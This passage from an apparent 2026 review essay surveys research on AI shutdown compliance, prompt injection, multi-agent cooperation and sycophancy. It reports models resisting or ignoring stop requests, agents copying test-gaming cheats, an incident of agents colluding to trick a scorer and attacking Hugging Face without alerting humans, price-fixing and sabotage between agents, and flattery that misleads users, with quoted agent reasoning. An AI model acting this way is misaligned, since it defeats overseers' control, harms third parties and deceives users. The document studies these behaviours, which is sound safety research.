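The robot now does best by doing its job and stopping when asked. Because the converted goal depends only on the immediate reward for each action, the robot gains nothing by protecting its ability to earn rewards later. Hudson proves that, under a technical condition, the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. Two small grid simulations also produced the intended behaviour. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make systems perform much worse.

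The method is weak when the robot can block the worker's signal without lowering its score, because it would then score 10.1 either way. Hudson therefore advises developers to ensure that interference lowers the agent's score, which is easier to do for a physical switch than for conversation. A fluent agent might need only a sentence or two to talk a worker out of stopping it. The method also gives the agent no reason beyond its original goal to tell people when they should stop it.

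Hudson's robot accepts correction without any drive to communicate, so such a drive is not necessary for corrigibility, at least in theory. But the robot still has to recognise a legitimate request, because Hudson's definition covers only updates that arrive through "proper channels", which someone else has to define.

### Instructions from strangers

An agent that heeds everyone is not corrigible in the sense developers want. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) measures the compliance of twelve language models to find out which accept correction without being exploitable.

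This distinction is hard to enforce in language models because everything reaches them as text. When a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, the agent reads the emails in the same stream as the request. One email might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, and the agent might follow it. Planting instructions in material that an AI system will read is called prompt injection. An agent driven to notice and answer communication attempts everywhere would be a natural target for it.

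The usual remedy is to rank the sources of instructions. The developer's rules come first, then those of the company that deploys the agent, then the user's requests. Web pages, emails and files have no authority, so the agent should treat any instruction it finds there as information about what somebody wants. If a supplier's email says "cancel the order", the agent should understand the request and probably mention it to the user, but should not cancel the order because the supplier asked. Ranking therefore lets an agent take account of what anyone says while following instructions from only a few sources. It does not settle every conflict, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a question of governance.

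Current models resist crude injections well, but are much more vulnerable to subtle ones. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On one set of tasks, planted instructions with a fixed aim succeeded on the first try in 0% to 2.2% of cases. Planted instructions that stayed close to the user's task but led to a wrong result succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4% of cases, and in 7.5% to 32.4% when the attacker had three tries. *INFUSE* (2026), which included older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, reports that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average.

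The gap between crude and subtle attacks is to be expected in agents that infer unstated wishes. An order to send files to a stranger looks out of place in a request to book a hotel, but a wrong date looks like a detail the user might have wanted. Even at a 2% success rate per attempt, an agent that meets 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of falling for at least one.

### Whether models stop when told to

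A stop request can also be a prompt injection. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of seven models failed to obey a genuine request to stop, with and without a way to verify the sender, and how often it obeyed a false request planted in data it was reading. The results below are from a set of command-line tasks.

| | Did not stop, sender verifiable | Did not stop, sender not verifiable | Obeyed a planted request |
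|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When the models could not check who was speaking, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop, though DeepSeek is a partial exception. Biyani and colleagues conclude that when agents have no way to check, reducing one failure (ignoring genuine requests or obeying impostors) increases the other.

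Verification seems to ease the trade-off, much as the honesty tags in Forethought's draft policy would help a model recognise sincere offers. Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of cases without verification and in none with it, which suggests that it was wary of the sender rather than attached to its task. In 77% of those failures, the model carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay.

Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. In tests built from real programmers' conversations, only 1.4% of responses failed to comply, but about three-fifths of those failures came after the model had confirmed the request. The models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning containing an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This looks as much like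 a misunderstanding of the message as a rejection of its authority. However, stated reasons are weak evidence of motives, and the models gave no explanation for about half of their failures on one set of programming tasks.

Researchers disagree more sharply about earlier results. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, and the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when it would interrupt their task. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that put shutdown above everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. According to Thorstad, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly what compliance required, even when the models learned that more capable systems would replace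 them.

Thorstad takes this as weak evidence for catastrophic danger. The test involved no serious harm, it covered a single task, the stubborn resistance came mostly from one model, and clearer instructions removed it. On this reading, the models had two conflicting orders and it was unclear which took priority. The sensitivity to wording counts against a strong wish to survive, but it does less to answer Russell's point about the coffee, which never depended on such a wish. A model that resists shutdown to finish its task behaves as his argument predicts, and an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works.

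AIs may also resist correction out of loyalty to other machines. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, the concern for others that Byrnes and Viteri hope to instil could lead an AI to resist an order to shut down another AI.

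None of these rates accounts for an agent that prevents people from making the request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their test.

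## What language-model agents do when they talk to one another

An agent that takes messages into account will receive many from other AI systems. Developers now run language-model agents in groups that share code, notes and chat, and agents have begun to encounter unfamiliar agents in markets. To test whether a message channel makes such agents cooperate, researchers can have them play the same game with and without one. They also have to ask who benefits, because agents can cooperate against someone outside the conversation.

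### Games with and without messages

Early language-model agents cooperated poorly. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), agents shared a resource, such as a fishing ground, that would run out if they took too much. Each simulation had five agents, all running on copies of the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Only the most powerful models sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues found that communication was key to these successes.

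Newer agents coordinate well when honesty is in their interest. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a small pilot study of a four-player stag hunt in which each agent could send one word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% among four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups of two pairs of related models. Cheap-talk theory predicts such gains in a stag hunt.

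In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested games with more conflict. They had 19,200 pairs of small open models each play ten rounds of one of four games, and half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

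However, the gain was about as large in Harmony, a game where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Without messages, nearly all pairs of Qwen agents switched actions every round there, and most of these pairs switched in step, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. They averaged 2.5 points a round, when steady cooperation would have earned them 5. Much of the apparent cooperation in this experiment therefore came from erratic players becoming steadier. Messages made play steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, made it less steady in 5 and made no significant difference in the other 20.

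*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studied groups of agents that could contribute to a common benefit. Cooperation averaged 59% without messages and 92% when everyone could read them. Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%, but Qwen's reached only 62%, and Qwen lied while defecting. When agents could send only private messages, average cooperation was 70%, and Gemini's fell to 31.5%, from 55.5% without messages. The researchers blame side deals and promises that nobody could enforce.

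Talking can also fail to produce cooperation among copies of an agent, although in theory they could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma simply by reasoning alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to defect at the same time.

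In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents bargained over shares of a limited supply. When their needs competed most, talking raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, but they still found the best joint outcome in only 33% of rounds.

Even agents with the same goal may not share the information they have. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in groups talked readily enough, but their discussions converged on the information they already had in common.

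All these results concern models talking to models. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested whether communication also sustains cooperation between a person and an AI.

### Conversations without a task

In these games the researchers gave the agents a goal. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 without one, telling them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. Anthropic analyses 200 such conversations of 30 turns each in the model's system card (2025), a report on the developer's tests of the model. The copies nearly always began with philosophical talk about consciousness and moved on to profuse thanks. Most conversations then turned to cosmic unity, and many dwindled into emoji or silence. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called the end state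 a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's warmth. Suppose every reply is 10% warmer than the message before it. After n turns, the warmth has grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{\,n}$$

This is about 2 after 7 turns and 17 after 30. The explanation also fits Anthropic's observation that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with many thanks but before any bliss. In about 13% of automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, it still reached the same blissful state within 50 turns.

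Later models also drift, though not always towards the same content or style. According to *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), models from four developers, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reach the spiritual phases in the first half of a conversation and stay there. In Ko and Geiping's 20-turn debates, copies of the same model settled into a style and content typical of that model, even when the researchers gave them no side to argue. When different models talked to each other, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, lists "performativity" as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5.

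Oudeyer and Kaplan's curious robot would have lost interest in such a partner once it could predict the replies. An agent that finds answering worthwhile in itself can keep going even when the replies are predictable, and if its partner is built the same way, neither gives the other a reason to stop. This is harmless in an experiment, but it would be a problem for anyone waiting for the agents to finish a job.

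### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Agents that have both a task and a rule also take cues from their peers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

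Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The software marked a submission "accepted" if its code passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was often enough to prompt cheating, raising GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%.

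Vaid's follow-up experiments suggest that the agents took "accepted" as permission. A sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had seen nobody else cheat. When Vaid added a note that auditors had later overturned the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat in nearly every case. The record also showed them a method that worked. Who had written the cheat mattered less. All 84 agents copied one that they believed was a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt.

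Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each to see how far cheating could spread. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Over four rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks worked on a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

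Messages in the team chat affected cheating differently from code in the record:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled cheat, no chat message | 64% |
| Unlabelled cheat, the cheater recommends it in chat | 63% |
| Unlabelled cheat, an honest agent warns against it in chat | 21% |
| Accepted cheat, an honest agent warns against it in chat | 82% |

The cheater's recommendation had no effect on cheating, while the honest agent's warning cut it by two-thirds. In these experiments, agents learned to cheat from their teammates' work and the labels on it, and talk mostly discouraged cheating. But the warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

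### Agents that helped each other break in

Vaid's cheaters did nothing for their teammates, so their behaviour was more conformity than cooperation. A real incident in July 2026 involved both conformity and cooperation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

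About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they worked together on ways to trick the automatic scorer. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group. AI systems produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

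Helping peers seems to have influenced how the agents worked more than why they attacked. They mostly shared their discoveries even when this didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that used others' work without contributing. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn from the attempt. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." In a social dilemma, researchers would count this as outstanding cooperation, because the agents gave up something of their own for a shared benefit when no one could force them to.

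Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few reported their concerns to the message board instead, treating their peers as the authority.

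The agents sometimes restrained one another on the board too. One wanted to email a stranger to ask for access to some data, but first asked the others for consent. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea, even though it was already using a computer that the agents had broken into.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation means that all parties do better, but this doesn't specify who counts as a party. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate by both refusing to confess, which helps them but is bad for anyone who wants the crime solved.

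Pricing works in the same way. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them 10, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Suppose competition would have pushed the price down to 11 and the agents agree on 14. Each buyer who still buys pays the sellers 3 more. A buyer willing to pay only 13 no longer buys, so that buyer and the seller both lose what they would have gained from the sale. A researcher who measured only the sellers' payoffs would conclude that communication had made the agents more cooperative.

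The agents kept colluding after their communication channel was closed, matching one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Developers therefore cannot prevent this kind of cooperation just by forbidding agents to talk.

Agents may also settle their differences at the expense of their users. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies quickly began to sabotage each other's work. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, sometimes after locking the others out. In several runs they held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

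A truce was clearly better than sabotage, and in many of the runs that ended well the agents asked a human to step in. But when they relied on a contest, the agents themselves decided whose user would be disappointed. The contest was not entirely fair either, because in one run the agent working in the language Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others and was likely to favour Rust.

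### Whether the drive can favour people

A defender of communicative responsiveness can reply that developers should direct the drive towards people, or towards an agent's legitimate principals, and give other AI systems less weight. Models already give some sources of instructions more authority than others, and a message from an AI teammate could have as little authority as text on a web page.

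Some evidence suggests that this is possible. In 84 of Vaid's cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, so it isn't clear how far this extends. Vaid also cites Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

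A stated rule is not enough to direct the drive, since all of Vaid's agents had instructions that forbade the cheat. Loyalty to a principal might not have helped either, because an agent eager to do what its principal wants could read "accepted" as the principal's verdict. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

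Giving peers a lower weight also works badly when there are many of them. Suppose an agent values a benefit to a peer at a fraction w of an equal benefit to a person. It will help n peers gain b each, at a cost of h to people, when

$$w\,n\,b > h$$

If w is 0.1, b is 1 and h is 100, the agent refuses to help ten peers but helps 1,200 of them, because 0.1 × 1,200 is 120, which is more than h. A strict ranking like Nayebi's, in which no amount of a lower good can outweigh a higher one, would avoid this, but only if the agent noticed that it was harming people.

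If developers instead taught agents to distrust their peers, the agents would lose some of the benefit of peer warnings, which reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. Anthropic found that its models had trouble both spotting a liar among their sources and heeding a lone colleague who held the decisive fact. It argues that making agents generally more sceptical or more trusting would fix one problem but worsen the other.

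The deeper problem is that the people who get hurt are often not part of the conversation. The price-fixing agents were serving their principals, the sellers, so greater loyalty to principals would not have protected the buyers. Neither the buyers nor the staff of Hugging Face had sent the agents any messages. A drive to notice and answer attempts to communicate gives an agent no reason to consider people who never address it, while its peers may address it thousands of times. The agent would need some other motive to care about those people.

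Developers could also add someone to the channel to speak for them. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 when two did. Vaid recommends that such warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no colleague assigned to object, and the few that considered telling a human never did.

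## How answering people turns into agreeing with them

An agent that attends closely to people can learn what they like to hear as well as what they want to know. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a person in a way that is untruthful or harms that person's interests. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer when the user objects, endorse whatever opinion the user expresses, praise poor work, or approve of conduct that harms the user or somebody else.

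Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one test, the researchers replied to the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, which cut accuracy by as much as 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

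In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) add the concept of social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's words but probably gives them the answer they were hoping for.

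### Telling flattery from a change of mind

Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. One test for sycophancy is whether the answer would change if the user's view changed but the evidence stayed the same. Suppose a tenant who hopes to get a dog pastes in a clause from a lease and asks whether it allows dogs. The model should give the same answer it would give a landlord who hopes the clause forbids them. If the tenant then points out a second clause, the evidence has changed and the model should reconsider.

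An objection can itself be evidence. Suppose the model is 95% sure of its answer, and users like this one object to 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, the model's confidence should be

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.6} \approx 0.90$$

The model might check its work, but it should not change its answer. If the user is a specialist who objects to only 2% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.30 that the model's answer is right, and the model should probably change it. The test therefore has to hold the user's expertise fixed as well.

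The test misses some flattery. A model that calls every poem a masterpiece passes because its answer never changes, so researchers also have to compare the praise with the quality of the work. The test is also less suited to social sycophancy, because the view a user states may differ from the one they want to hear. When a user describes a quarrel, a better check is to have the other party describe the same events and see whether the model reverses its verdict.

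Sycophancy also differs from accepting correction. If the dock worker orders the robot to put down a crate and has the authority to do so, a corrigible robot puts it down. But her authority doesn't change what is in the crate, so the robot can obey her and still report that the crate holds no glass.

### How training multiplies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how preference training can turn a slight taste for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can either agree (A) or correct the user (C). Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The usual model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, converts this win rate into a gap between the two rewards:

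$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_C)}} = 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad r_A - r_C = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The developer then looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus the usual penalty for departing from the original model π₀:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where β is the weight of the penalty and D is the KL divergence, measured here with natural logarithms. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^{r(y)/β} and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing become

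$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(C)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(C)} \times e^{(\ln 1.5)/0.1} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(C)} \times 1.5^{10} \approx 58 \times \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(C)}$$

A model that originally agreed with mistaken users 5% of the time would do so 75% of the time. The same process can also reduce sycophancy. If raters preferred the agreeing answer in only 45% of comparisons, the odds of agreeing would fall by a factor of about 7.

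This calculation assumes that the 60% applies to every pair of answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches the best possible policy. Real training only approximates these conditions. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed with mistaken users. If it did so once in 10,000 times, it would still do so less than 1% of the time after training.

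Shapira and colleagues also show that counting wins can mislead. Suppose one correction in ten is excellent, and agreement wins 60% of comparisons with ordinary corrections but only 1% with excellent ones. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model agree less.

To find out how often rewards favour agreement in practice, they took factual questions, added pressure from a user towards a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on these questions and rarer on the others.

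### How much raters favour agreement

The 60% is only an example. Sharma and colleagues had a language model label 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A win rate of 56% would still multiply the odds of agreeing by about 11 in the calculation above. Raters also favoured truthful answers, which works against agreement whenever the user is wrong.

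The researchers then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096. The better results for corrections with explanations also suggest that brief corrections sometimes score lower because they are too short to be useful.

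Newer evidence suggests that raters are less biased toward agreement than they seemed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three datasets of human preferences and separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three datasets. In each dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

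The exceptions are large, however. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the margin was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, a collection with raters from five countries, it was −2.3 points. This difference fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters who wrote the question will reward agreement with their own mistakes. But the collections differ in their questions and instructions too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the conjecture is right.

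Preference training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms increased during that training, and it did not remove the rest.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

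OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

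Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the pre-release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the test results are good.

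### Effects on people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel where the Reddit consensus was against them, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, others discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight turns with an approving or disapproving model. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

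| | Imagined quarrel, 804 people | Imagined quarrel, 801 people | Own quarrel, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

For people discussing their own quarrels, these changes amount to about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

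Changing the tone of the reply made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human or an AI wrote it. Labelling replies as AI-written would therefore probably not protect anyone.

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those who received approval were more willing to come back for advice. In the live experiment, they gave these ratings after the whole conversation. Rewarding a model for entire conversations may encourage it to ask useful questions, but this can still reward flattery if the measure is the user's satisfaction.

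No group received a neutral reply, so the experiments cannot show how much the approval hardened people and how much the disapproval softened them. They also measured only intentions after a single exchange, not whether anyone later made peace.

### Training a model to be warm

A warm tone did not change people's judgements in those experiments, but training a model to be warm can make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model replies from 1,617 real conversations more warmly. They instructed it to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every fact unchanged, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained five models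 on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

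Warmth itself seems to cause the problem. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies, those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also mostly matched the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they were still able to answer correctly, and a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

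Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection from human writing, where people who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. If so, Viteri's plan to raise a model by conversation with good parents would need parents who often disagree kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but they have not tested whether this keeps a model both warm and honest.

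### Conversations that reinforce delusions

Some people have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether this could happen to a careful reasoner. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could spiral into delusion, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy. This still happened when the chatbot could not make false claims, and when the user knew that it might be sycophantic.

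A simpler example shows how true statements can mislead. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that he has found a flaw in modern physics. A relevant fact picked at random would support him 60% of the time if he were right and 40% if he were wrong. If he assumes that the chatbot picks facts at random, each supporting fact multiplies his odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the chatbot actually mentions only supporting facts, one per message, then ten messages will multiply his odds by about 58 and raise his confidence from 5% to 75%.

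Now suppose someone warns him, and he assumes the chatbot chooses half its facts to please him. He expects a supporting fact with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if he is right, and 0.7 if he is wrong. Each supporting fact now multiplies his odds by only 8/7, but after 30 messages he is still 74% confident. His confidence grows more slowly after the warning, but it still grows because he underestimates how selective the chatbot is. Thirty supporting facts in a row ought to make him suspicious, so a chatbot that occasionally disagreed might mislead him more effectively.

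Models of this kind show that a spiral is possible, but not how often one happens. They also leave out the user's influence on the chatbot. If a person returns a chatbot's enthusiasm, each may make the other more enthusiastic, as two copies of Claude seem to do when they talk without a task.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. The states, which still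 have to prove these claims, want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that the company conceded no system can be perfect and offered to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Parental controls and break reminders may limit how long a vulnerable person spends with a chatbot, but they don't make the chatbot more likely to disagree with that person.

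### Rates and remedies in 2026

Models now differ widely in sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to draw them into inappropriate agreement. With no other context, the rate ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. The lowest rate shows that a developer can nearly eliminate sycophancy on this test. But the users were synthetic and each model gave only one reply to each message, so the figures don't measure how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Newer models have also come out since.

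Many assistants now remember facts about their users, and this can make them more sycophantic. The researchers added a one-paragraph profile of the user, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both:

| Added before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| User's profile | +7.0 |
| User's profile, then a conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| User's profile, then unrelated maths and science | +2.4 |
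| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Unrelated maths and science without a profile | −1.5 |

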